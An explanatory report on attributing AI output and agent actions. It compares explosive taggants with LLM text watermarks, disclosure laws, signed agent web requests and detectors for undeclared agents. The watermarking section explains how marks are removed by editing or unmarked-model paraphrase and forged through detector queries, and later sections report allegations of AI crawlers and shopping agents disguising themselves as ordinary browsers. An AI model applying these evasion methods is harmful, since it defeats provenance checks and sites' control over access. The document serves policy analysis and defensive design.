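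OTA's advisers disagreed sharply about whether bombers would evade the tags. Explosives experts in industry and government thought that bombers would remove the tags, steal untagged material or make their own. Police and specialists in terrorism thought that most bombers would not bother. Airline passenger screening gave this second view some support, since it had turned up thousands of weapons even though ways around it were easy to think of. OTA sided with the police. It estimated that vandals, experimenters and mentally disturbed people, mostly with little training, carried out about three-quarters of bombings. That estimate assumes that the bombings with no known motive, which were the majority, resembled the rest.

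Congress did not pass the mandate. In October 1980 a House subcommittee voted to stop ATF from spending money on tagging research, and similar bans appeared in ATF's budget on and off until 1993. ATF spent nothing on this research between 1979 and 1996, and OTA's main safety questions remained unanswered. In the 1990s opponents could still argue that tags were untested, partly because Congress had restricted funding for the tests.

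### After Oklahoma City

In April 1995 a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City. A year later Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. Section 732 ordered the Treasury to study tags and allowed it to propose requiring them if the study supported doing so. A separate study covered black and smokeless powders.

In 1998, the National Research Council's committee found that tagging some explosives was technically feasible but advised against requiring it, because the likely benefits did not justify the costs at the level of bombing at the time. It recommended research so that a tested system would be ready if bombings with commercial high explosives increased. ATF agreed that it was too early to decide on a mandate.

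The cost depended heavily on which explosives needed tags. Particles of the size used in Switzerland would add about 9 cents to the price of a pound of explosive, and finer ones about 16 cents. ANFO cost 15 cents a pound, so the coarser particles would raise its price by 60% and the finer ones by over 100%. Premium dynamite, at $1.50 a pound, would rise by 6% to 11%. These figures exclude extra processing and record-keeping. At 9 cents a pound, the particles for all 5 billion pounds of American explosives would cost about $450 million a year. Cap-sensitive explosives, which an ordinary detonator can set off, made up less than 5% of the total, and tagging only those would cost less than $23 million.

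The second worry was that the tags would contaminate other materials. The particles may last indefinitely, and blasting in mines and quarries would scatter them through enormous quantities of rock. If tags from a gypsum quarry ended up in wallboard, investigators could find them in the rubble of a building that a bomber had attacked with a different explosive. Makers of glass, ceramics and computer chips also worried that tags would make their materials less pure. Switzerland's experience with tags offered little reassurance, because the country has almost no mining.

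Manufacturers also worried about lawsuits, because a tag might make an explosive more dangerous, and a code that helps police find the manufacturer also helps victims find a company that can pay damages. Calnan and Taslitz, in *An Analysis of the Legal Issues*, report that courts had dismissed suits against fertiliser makers over the Oklahoma City and World Trade Center bombings, reasoning that the companies could not have foreseen the crimes. The Oklahoma City case was under appeal when they wrote. Tags would probably have led to more lawsuits, but it is less clear that manufacturers would have lost them.

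The gunpowder industry and the National Rifle Association opposed tagging too. Many shooters load their own ammunition, and they did not want an additive that might affect how powder burns. Tracing powder would also require shops to record who bought it, creating something close to the register of gun owners that the association has long opposed. But exempting powder would weaken the scheme considerably. According to ATF, black or smokeless powder was used in 22% of bombings and attempted bombings from 1991 to 1995, and dynamite and water gels in only 1%. OTA had warned that criminals could easily switch to pipe bombs if only high explosives carried tags.

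Supporters could answer that the number of bombings is a poor measure of the harm. Dynamite and water gels accounted for 5% of incidents over the two decades to 1995, but about 14% of deaths from 1979 onwards. Ammonium nitrate bombs also need a detonator and usually a cap-sensitive booster, so tagging the booster might help to trace a large ANFO bomb even if the ANFO itself was untagged. The committee took this idea seriously but wanted tests with bombs of 1,000 pounds or more, because nobody knew whether enough tags from a small booster would survive the blast and be found.

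The committee's advice seems right for ANFO, where the cost was high and contamination was a serious concern. The case against tagging cap-sensitive explosives is weaker. These explosives were a small and relatively expensive part of the market, and buyers' records already existed, so the remaining objections were mostly that tests were missing and that tags would help solve few bombings.

### Codes on the packaging in Europe

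The European Union also considered Swiss-style tags. In August 2006, British police said they had stopped a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives disguised as drinks. The EU's justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, then wanted tags to top the agenda at a conference that November, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest*. Tags in commercial blasting explosives would not have helped against the plotters' homemade explosives.

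The EU instead chose to put codes on the outside of explosives. Directive 2008/43/EC requires civil explosives and their smallest packages to carry a unique identifier that people and scanners can read. The identifier shows the country, the factory and the product. Companies must record who holds each item as it moves through the supply chain, keep the data for ten years and be able to answer official enquiries outside working hours. A 2012 amendment delayed compulsory marking until April 2013 and full record-keeping until April 2015. Directive 2014/28/EU later replaced the parent law but kept the principle of unique identification and traceability. Explosives mixed at the blasting site, or pumped from a truck straight into a borehole, are exempt.

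A printed code avoids most of the American objections because nothing goes into the explosive, so the code cannot make it unstable or contaminate a quarry. It can also identify a single item, which the Swiss factories could not do with particles. But an explosion normally destroys the code. The European system works well for identifying whose store a stolen cartridge came from and for tracing a bomb that police find intact. After an explosion, it may only help police check which explosives are missing.

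### Searches of people and records of buyers

The National Research Council observed that detection markers are more likely than identification tags to provoke claims of invasion of privacy or false imprisonment. When a marker sets off an alarm, a guard stops a traveller and opens a bag. Investigators look for tags in the wreckage after a crime, so finding them doesn't involve searching travellers.

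Many of those claims might fail. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but Calnan and Taslitz, law professors who served on the committee, point to a Supreme Court ruling that a dog sniffing luggage is not a search, because the dog reveals only whether the bag contains something illegal and nobody has to open it. They suggest that courts could treat many explosives detectors the same way, though not if police pointed one at a home. Courts have also accepted routine screening of passengers for safety.

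The comparison is about who might sue, and its result changes if the concern is how much information others hold about innocent people. Tags, unlike markers, are of limited use without a record of every buyer, and nearly all buyers will never harm anyone. In the United States, such records already existed for high explosives, so tags would have reduced those buyers' privacy only a little more, but the records would have been new for gunpowder.

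### From explosives to AI agents

Home-made explosives are the closest parallel to open-weight models, because a person who uses either can avoid a supplier's marks and records. British officials told the National Research Council that tight control of commercial explosives had pushed the Irish Republican Army into making its own, which they regarded as a sign of success. Home-made bombs could still do great damage, but they were bulkier and had to be carried in a lorry rather than a beer keg. Making explosives also takes skill and can kill the maker, a danger that running an open-weight model does not involve. Each bomber must also make a new batch, whereas once one person has removed a mark from a model, thousands of others can copy the result at no cost.

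Easy copying also makes forgery easier. To frame a Swiss factory, a bomber would have to obtain particles with the factory's code and mix them into the bomb, but anyone can copy an AI agent's name into a web request or paste another model's text into a message. A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge, though anyone who steals the signing key can produce genuine signatures. People also honestly copy AI-written passages into their own documents, so a mark may turn up, like quarry tags in wallboard, where no AI took the action under investigation.

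The main costs that counted against American explosive tags mostly disappear for AI agents. Adding a code to a digital message costs almost nothing, and software can give each running agent its own identifier without any machinery to clean between batches. Detailed attribution is therefore more practical for agents than it was for dynamite. The main drawback becomes the loss of privacy, since a separate code for every agent makes it easier to follow one person's activities.

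Comparing solve rates, as in the Swiss case, could mislead anyone evaluating a similar scheme for AI agents. Deployers who give their agents identifiers will tend to have registered accounts and reputations to protect, so investigators would probably trace more of the incidents involving their agents even if the identifiers did nothing. A fair comparison needs similar deployers and similar incidents with and without identifiers.

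The other large difference is that AI vendors have the relevant records in their logs, whereas Swiss investigators often had a code but lacked the sales records to go with it. But the victim of an AI agent often has no code that points to the right log entries. Such a code would not need to contain anyone's name, because the vendor could look up the account if the law required it.

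## Watermarks, labels and duties to disclose AI

An AI model can leave a watermark in ordinary prose through its choice of words, without adding any characters. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI companies to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, and Anthropic and other companies have turned to watermarks for text. Anthropic's watermark shows that its model Claude was probably involved in the writing. Researchers have also designed watermarks that could identify the user, which is much harder.

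### How a key marks a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next one at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed hiding a signal in these draws. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes their method.

1. Before each draw, software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, $\gamma$.
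2. The software adds a small bonus, $\delta$, to the score of every green token. Where several words would do, the model now picks a green one more often. Where only one word fits, its score is so far ahead that the bonus changes nothing.
3. Later, a detector that holds the key rebuilds the lists for a suspect text and counts the green tokens.

People who write without the key should land on green about $\gamma$ of the time. The detector measures how far a text exceeds that:

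$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $g$ is the number that are green. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) applies the formula to agents that work with images as well as text.

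Suppose a letter has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and 130 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so $z$ is 4.24. A score at least this high would occur by chance about 1 time in 90,000, which is strong evidence of a watermark when checking a single letter.

The true figure is slightly worse, about 1 in 75,000, because the formula only approximates a count of coin tosses. Real prose also repeats itself, so its tokens are not independent as coin tosses are. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors based on $z$ produce more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. A larger bonus would raise the score and make the mark harder to remove, but it would also make the text worse because the model would pass over better words.

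### A separate key for every user

Suppose a vendor with 10 million users gives each a separate key. Someone sends a threatening letter of 200 tokens, and the vendor tries every key on it. The sender's key scores 4.24. Each wrong key has a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring at least as high, so the keys of about 110 innocent users match too.

The search would not show that the vendor's model wrote the letter, because a letter written by a person would also produce about 110 matches. With a single key the vendor could detect its model's text, but it lost that ability by splitting the key into 10 million. It could restore detection by adding a second mark with a shared key, but both marks would depend on the same word choices, so strengthening one would weaken the other.

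A longer text solves the problem. If 65% of the tokens are still green, $z$ equals $0.3\sqrt{T}$, so 400 tokens give $z = 6$ and the expected number of false matches falls to about 0.01. The required length grows slowly with the number of users, so a vendor with a billion users would need about 500 tokens for the same result.

A short text can still help if investigators have other evidence that narrows the list of suspects. With ten suspects instead of 10 million, the chance that the 200-token letter matches any innocent suspect's key is about 1 in 9,000. Giving each user a separate key therefore works much better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a suspect among all users.

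### Writing a number into the text

A vendor can use one key and write a user number into the text instead of testing millions of keys. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) notes that most current methods are "zero-bit", meaning their marks carry no message. A message of $b$ bits can distinguish $2^b$ users or models, so 10 million users need 24 bits.

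The simplest design uses the key to assign each token to one of the 24 bits. The software favours the green list if the bit is 1 and the red list if it is 0. The decoder then recovers each bit by a majority vote among its tokens. In a text of 200 tokens, each bit gets about eight. If each token lands on the favoured list 65% of the time, each vote is correct about 80% of the time, and all 24 are correct in only about one text in 200.

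Published methods do much better, though often with a stronger signal. *Look It Up* (2026) reports that a method by Yoo and colleagues recovers a 16-bit message from a short text about 74% of the time and a 24-bit message about 30% of the time. DERMARK, which adjusts how many tokens each part of the message gets, recovers 24 bits about 90% of the time from roughly 100 tokens. Trying every possible message raises accuracy to nearly 99% for 16 bits, but the computation doubles with each extra bit. A more efficient search still took about 2.3 hours per text to extract 32 bits.

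Even a 10% error rate is dangerous, because ten million users fill about 60% of the 16.8 million possible 24-bit numbers, so a garbled number will usually belong to another user. Adding ten bits would leave most numbers unused and expose most errors, but the same text would then have fewer tokens for each bit. *WeaveMark* (2026) describes this trade-off between accuracy, text quality and message length, and spreads an error-correcting code over the text to improve the trade-off.

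*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark in which every token carries evidence about every bit of the message. In tests with messages of up to 64 bits, it recovered the whole message more often than eight earlier methods. The decoder also gives a confidence level for each bit, which would help an investigator who can't recover the whole message. With 16 reliable bits out of 24, for example, the investigator could narrow 16.8 million possible numbers to 256.

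### Removing and forging a mark

Editing weakens a watermark quickly when each green list depends on the previous token. If someone replaces a quarter of the 200-token letter's words at random, only about 56% of the tokens keep their signal, because both a token and the one before it must survive. The score falls from 4.24 to about 2.4, and about one human text in 120 would score as high.

With a single fixed green list, the same editing would leave a score of 3.2, or about 1 in 1,400. But a fixed list makes the watermark easier to forge, because anyone who collects enough marked text can see which words appear unusually often and use them.

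Access to a detector also helps forgers. Suppose a forger has a human-written text with 100 green tokens out of 200 and can see its exact score. The forger swaps words one at a time and keeps each swap that raises the score. With a fixed green list, the forger would need about 140 tries on average to reach 130 green tokens. This is a good reason to limit how often people can query a detector and how precise its answers are, although these limits also prevent ordinary recipients from checking suspicious letters.

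Forgery would do more harm if watermarks identified users. A forger could paste parts of a marked text from someone's blog into a threat and cast suspicion on the blogger. With today's watermarks, the same forgery would only make it look as if a model had written the threat.

### The marks that companies use

Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a key and the last few words replace the random number that would otherwise settle the next word. The watermark doesn't favour a list of words, and over many texts the model uses each word as often as it would without the watermark. The detector checks whether the words in a text agree with the choices the key would have produced.

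Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects quality by serving watermarked answers to some Gemini users, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. It is weaker in code and factual passages, where the model has fewer options for the next word.

The law describes such marks as a way to detect AI, but they also identify the model's developer, because each company has its own secret key. Anthropic's detector can find only Claude's mark. But a positive result does not show which company provided access to Claude, because the text also carries the watermark when customers use the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An investigator would still have to find out which of these companies had the account.

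Factories that make plastic explosives all use the same short list of markers, but each AI developer has its own watermark detector. To learn whether any AI wrote a letter, a reader must try every detector, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If 50 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, about 39% of human texts would set off at least one. A shared watermarking key would avoid this, but each company that held it could forge the others' marks.

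Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected watermark as a sign that Claude may have generated the text or only processed it. If someone writes a letter in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every English word. If Claude only corrects the spelling, there may be too few changes to detect. In December 2026 Anthropic's text detector was in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses.

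For files, Anthropic uses Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software computes a short digest of the file, which changes if anyone alters the content, and signs it together with a statement of where the file came from. Anyone can check the signature, and nobody can forge it without the signing key, but a screenshot of the file loses the credential. A watermark is easier to forge but harder to lose, so the two methods complement each other. Prose pasted into a message has nowhere to store a credential, so it needs the watermark instead.

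### Recognising a model without a mark

Model fingerprinting uses patterns in a model's output that nobody added deliberately. A researcher collects samples from several models and trains a classifier on their phrasing, punctuation and layout. The classifier estimates which model a new text most resembles. If an agent answers messages, an investigator can also send the same questions to the agent and to each candidate model and compare the replies.

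A watermark's designer can calculate how often unwatermarked text would reach a given score by chance. The error rate of a fingerprint, which relies on a model's writing habits, has to be measured in tests and may change if a deployer asks the model for a different style. A classifier trained on ten models may also attribute an eleventh model's text to the most similar of the ten. At best, a fingerprint identifies the model but not the customer, because two customers who use the same model in the same way produce text with the same habits.

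*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark. A developer can use these traces to show that somebody trained a model on its outputs. But text with a faint trace of one company's watermark might also come from another company's model.

### What the laws require

The laws place most of these duties on providers, the companies that offer an AI system to the public. The table shows what each rule requires and who can be identified as a result.

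| Rule | Detection | Attribution to the provider | Attribution to a user or principal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2): marking | Required for text, images, audio and video | Encouraged | Not required | In force since 2 August; since 2 December for older systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1): dealing with people | Required | Not required | Guidelines tell agents to disclose whom they act for | In force since 2 August |
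| California AI Transparency Act | Required for images, audio and video | Required | Not required | In force since 2 August; more duties from January 2027 |
| California bot disclosure law | Required in some sales and election messages | Not required | Not required | In force since July 2019 |
| China's labelling measures | Required | Required | Not required in the label | In force since 1 September 2025 |

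The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how providers can meet the EU's marking duty. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. The code calls for signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio, video and documents. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and texts of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026) need none. The threshold matches the worked example above, where the text was long enough for detection but far too short to identify one user among 10 million.

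The code encourages providers to name themselves and their system in the metadata, but directs them to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Logging outputs is optional, but a provider that logs them must give users control over what it keeps. Detection can also reduce privacy, because checking a private letter may mean uploading it to an AI company. The code requires the company to delete the letter immediately after the check.

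The code gives providers more freedom on accuracy, as it sets no maximum error rate. They will initially rely on their own tests because common benchmarks do not exist (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal showing which detector to use. Breaking the underlying law can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

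The EU's approach to agents is much less protective of anonymity. Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. In guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) adds that agents must disclose their principal, "the person on whose behalf they are acting". Read literally, the guidelines would require an agent that phones a store to ask about a price to name the shopper it is acting for, although the shopper could make the same call anonymously. The guidelines are not binding, and courts may decide that the law requires less.

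The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the state's main law on AI disclosure, covers providers with more than a million monthly users and does not apply to text. It requires a hidden disclosure that conveys, as far as is technically feasible, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free detection tool, which must not reveal personal data found in the content.

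The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines personal data as information reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user, but excludes anything contained in a digital signature. The exception matters because, under the bill, a signature can identify a user. From January 2027, large online platforms must show people the available information about a file's origin and may not knowingly remove it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

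California's older bot law puts the duty to disclose on whoever uses the bot. It prohibits using a bot to deceive a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Saying clearly that the account is a bot is enough to comply, so the deployer does not have to identify itself.

China requires AI-generated content to carry both a label people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. An audio clip, for instance, may carry the Morse code for "AI" (short, long, short, short). According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the hidden label must contain the provider's name or code and a unique number for the content. The standard permits watermarks but does not require them.

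The Chinese label has no field for a user's name. But if the provider records which account received each numbered item, the number can be used to trace a user, and so could California's unique identifier. Police would need the provider's records to do this, and other people couldn't identify the user from the number alone.

The measures also forbid people from maliciously deleting or forging labels, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains. The technical protection is weaker, because the standard reserves a field for protecting the label's integrity but does not require providers to use it. Without that protection, a forger can type in another company's code.

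### Clicks, payments and short commands

All these marks have to be placed in content, and much of what an agent does produces very little of it. For example, an agent paying an invoice has to enter the right payee, amount and date, and changing the amount to embed a watermark would make the payment wrong.

Even a perfect watermark can be detected only if the agent makes enough free choices. If the watermark key marks half the options green and the agent always picks green, someone without the key would do the same for $n$ choices by chance with probability $(1/2)^n$. A chance match becomes rarer than 1 in 90,000 after 17 choices. Searching 10 million user keys with only 0.01 false matches expected takes about 30. A command to delete a folder may have only four or five tokens, nearly all of them fixed, which is too few free choices to detect a watermark from that command alone.

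The receiving website often doesn't see the model's tokens. For example, the model may write an instruction to press the third button, which the agent's software turns into a click. The site receives only the click, so any watermark in the instruction stays with the vendor and the deployer.

EU rules exempt most of this traffic. The Commission's guidelines exclude background calls between machines from the duty to tell people about an AI, if the outputs are not meant to reach a person. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, the guidelines also exempt short outputs, source code and communications between machines from the duty to mark AI-generated content.

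A watermark is easier to detect in an agent's longer writing. The written attack on Scott Shambaugh was about 1,100 words, or about 1,500 tokens. If 65% of those tokens had been green, $z$ would have been over 11. A watermark could have shown that a particular developer's model wrote the piece, but not whether the deployer had asked for it. A watermark would have been useless for the orders that reached Angie Chua's shop.

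### Models that anyone can run

Watermarking software usually runs alongside the model, at the step where the model's next token is picked. A company that runs its model on its own servers controls that software, but someone who downloads an open-weight model runs this step on their own machine and can leave out the watermark without retraining the model.

Developers can instead train a model to produce watermarked text by itself, which puts the mark in the published parameters. This makes the mark harder to remove, but a user can still weaken it by training the model further, or have an unmarked model paraphrase the text. A single capable unmarked model can remove the marks from every other model's text, so a duty to watermark is hard to evade only if it covers nearly all developers.

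Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to open-source AI systems, but not to a model published without a finished system around it. The Commission only encourages the developer of such a model to add marks. If a company builds a chatbot on the model and offers it in the EU, that company must mark the output. This works for businesses that want to sell openly, but a fraudster who builds a private system has little reason to comply.

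From January 2027, California will also forbid websites that host downloadable AI systems from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required disclosures. That could keep people from downloading, by default, an image generator that doesn't mark its images, but somebody could still download a compliant one and delete the lines of code that add the mark.

This gap limits how much a law should require a mark to reveal. A student or an office worker may not bother to remove a mark that shows only that Claude helped with a letter. A mark that identified its user would give many more people a reason to switch to an unmarked model, including people who only want to stay anonymous. Their text would then carry no mark to show even that an AI was involved.

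## Signed web requests and agents that pass as ordinary visitors

A website can recognise an AI agent by the name it gives, its network address, its behaviour, or a cryptographic signature on its requests. Names, published addresses and signatures all require cooperation from the company behind the agent. If that company wants its agent to pass as a person, the site can usually rely only on behaviour.

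### Names and addresses

Every browser identifies itself to websites in a line of text called the User-Agent string. An agent can put its own name there, and a site can then count its visits, slow it down or turn it away. But any program can send any name. An agent that drives an ordinary browser may also send that browser's name so that pages display properly. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, give both problems as reasons for a new internet standard.

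Network addresses are harder to fake, and some companies publish the addresses their agents use. However, many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and may have a bad reputation because of earlier tenants. Addresses don't help identify an agent that works inside a customer's own browser, because its requests come from the customer's home connection.

### How a signed request works

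Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google are writing the standard, Web Bot Auth, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. The agent's provider holds a private key for making signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them but not to make them.

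Suppose a company called Example Travel provides a booking agent, and the agent visits a hotel's website.

1. Key directory. Example Travel has already put its public key in a small file at a standard address on its own website.
2. Signed request. The agent's software signs a short statement containing the hotel's domain, the address of Example Travel's website, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. Three extra lines in the request carry the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address where the hotel can find the key.
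3. Fetching the key. The hotel's site downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file came from Example Travel's domain. It keeps a copy for later visits.
4. Verification. The site picks out the key with the right identifier and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody altered the statement or signed it with a different key.

Until the last step succeeds, the address in the request is unverified, and the draft forbids sites from basing any policy on it. Sites must also store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise, a dishonest agent could get its own key stored on one visit, then claim to be Example Travel on the next and sign with the same key. The site would accept the false name, and Example Travel would have no way of noticing.

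The minimum signature covers the hotel's domain and a period of time, but not the page or the contents of a form. Anyone who captures a signed request can reuse its signature on the same site until it expires. In a dispute over a booking, a minimum signature is therefore weak evidence that the agent sent that particular order. An agent can choose to sign more of the request, including a digest of the form. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

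A stolen key is a bigger problem because the draft has no way to cancel one immediately. Example Travel can remove the key from its directory, but a site will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's sample directory.

### Whom the signature names

A valid signature shows that somebody holding a key published at a certain web address signed the statement. That address usually belongs to the agent's provider, so the signature lets a website detect the agent and attribute the request to the provider. It does not identify the model, the customer's account or the person who gave the agent its task. Meunier and Major point out that it also does not show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request.

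The provider isn't always the deployer. Example Travel is both if it runs the agent for its customers. If it rents the agent to other firms and signs for all of them with one key, the hotel can't tell which firm was running it. A provider can use a separate key and directory for each agent it wants sites to distinguish. It can also abandon its address and set up another. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this because it is meant for honest providers that want sites to recognise their agents.

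Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, since websites could use the key to track that person. A large provider can easily follow this advice because each of its customers can hide among the others. The advice is harder to follow for a programmer who runs a single agent under a personal domain, because every signature from that domain points to the same person.

A site can't conclude anything about a visitor from a missing signature, "not that it is automated, not that it is human", in the draft's words. The visitor may not be using the signing scheme.

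### Adoption and the work at the IETF

Cloudflare first proposed the idea in May 2025. According to *web-bot-auth*, an online guide to the protocol, the IETF's working group was due to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. In September it was still working on a draft. Some companies have already been using early versions, and the September draft lets websites accept an older format that existing agents still send.

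*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, reports that some agents running in the cloud now sign their requests. Agents that work inside a customer's browser or phone may be indistinguishable from the customer. Most web requests are still unsigned, but most of the unsigned requests may come from people, so this alone is weak evidence of how many agents sign.

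A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a provider publish a card stating an agent's identity, purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The draft was co-written by an employee of Amazon, which has been trying to keep other companies' undeclared agents out of its store.

None of this lets a website learn whom an agent is acting for. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF session on that question because agents increasingly act for users across several services and organisations, which makes their actions hard to audit. The IETF declined the request in July 2026 but held a session on AUDIT that November, at its 127th meeting in San Francisco. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (IETF, 2026), one of the proposals in this area, describes linked records from which an auditor could reconstruct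 everything from the user's intention to the final action, including each transfer of authority between agents.

Such sessions are held to explore whether there is enough agreement to start formal work, so standards for tracing an agent to its principal are well behind the standard for naming its provider.

### Detecting agents that do not declare themselves

Bot detectors usually sort visitors into people and bots. An AI agent using a real browser is neither a person nor a typical bot, so these detectors often misclassify it. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that two such detectors classified 39.1% and 34.5% of real agents as people. With a third category for AI agents, the detectors separated agents from all other visitors without error in all 30 training runs.

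That result comes from a controlled benchmark. The detectors recognised a trace left by the software that controls the browser, not by the AI model's reasoning. The trace may disappear if developers change that software.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a website built for the study. Technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The resulting detector caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one.

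Telling agents apart is a form of attribution, since it can link a visit to a particular product without anyone's cooperation. But a detector that does this can mistake a new agent for a familiar one, as classifiers that recognise a model's writing can, and an update can suddenly change an agent's behaviour.

It is also hard to know how often these detectors would flag real customers. When 1% of visits come from agents, as in the earlier example of a shop, the false-positive rate must be about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, researchers would have to run about 3,000 human visits through the detector without a single false alarm, since

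$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

The sample would need to include people who use screen readers, voice control or a keyboard without a mouse, because they are the customers most likely to type and scroll in unusual ways.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose robots.txt files disallowed all automated visitors. When it asked Perplexity's search service about these sites, it received detailed answers. Cloudflare also said that after sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, undeclared crawlers visited them while identifying themselves as an ordinary browser. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

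Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page only when a user's question requires it, so websites should not treat it like a crawler that gathers pages in bulk. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for millions of daily requests that came from Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers.

The test with new websites is good evidence that Perplexity's service obtained the pages somehow, since hardly anyone else knew they existed. It is weaker evidence that Perplexity sent all the other similar-looking traffic. A company that rents out browsers serves many customers, whose requests may come from the same addresses and follow the same patterns, so Cloudflare could have correctly identified the traffic as automated but attributed it to the wrong company. No court or outside investigator appears to have settled the question.

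### Amazon's suit over the Comet shopping agent

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about an agent that shops from inside a customer's own Amazon account. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the dispute goes back to November 2024, when Perplexity was buying goods for its subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop unless the two companies reached terms.

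In August 2025 Amazon complained again after detecting purchases by the Assistant in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Amazon had refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant. Perplexity had an obvious commercial reason to decline, because Amazon had already said it would block the Assistant.

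Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon's complaint described a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", and Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court considered Amazon's refusal decisive even if customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox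 browser, and the digital rights group EFF then supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reasoned that because customers used the Assistant on their own computers, they had accessed Amazon and Perplexity had not. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn people who use agents into criminals. They limited the ruling to the two hacking laws and the facts before them, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

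Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that conflicts with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

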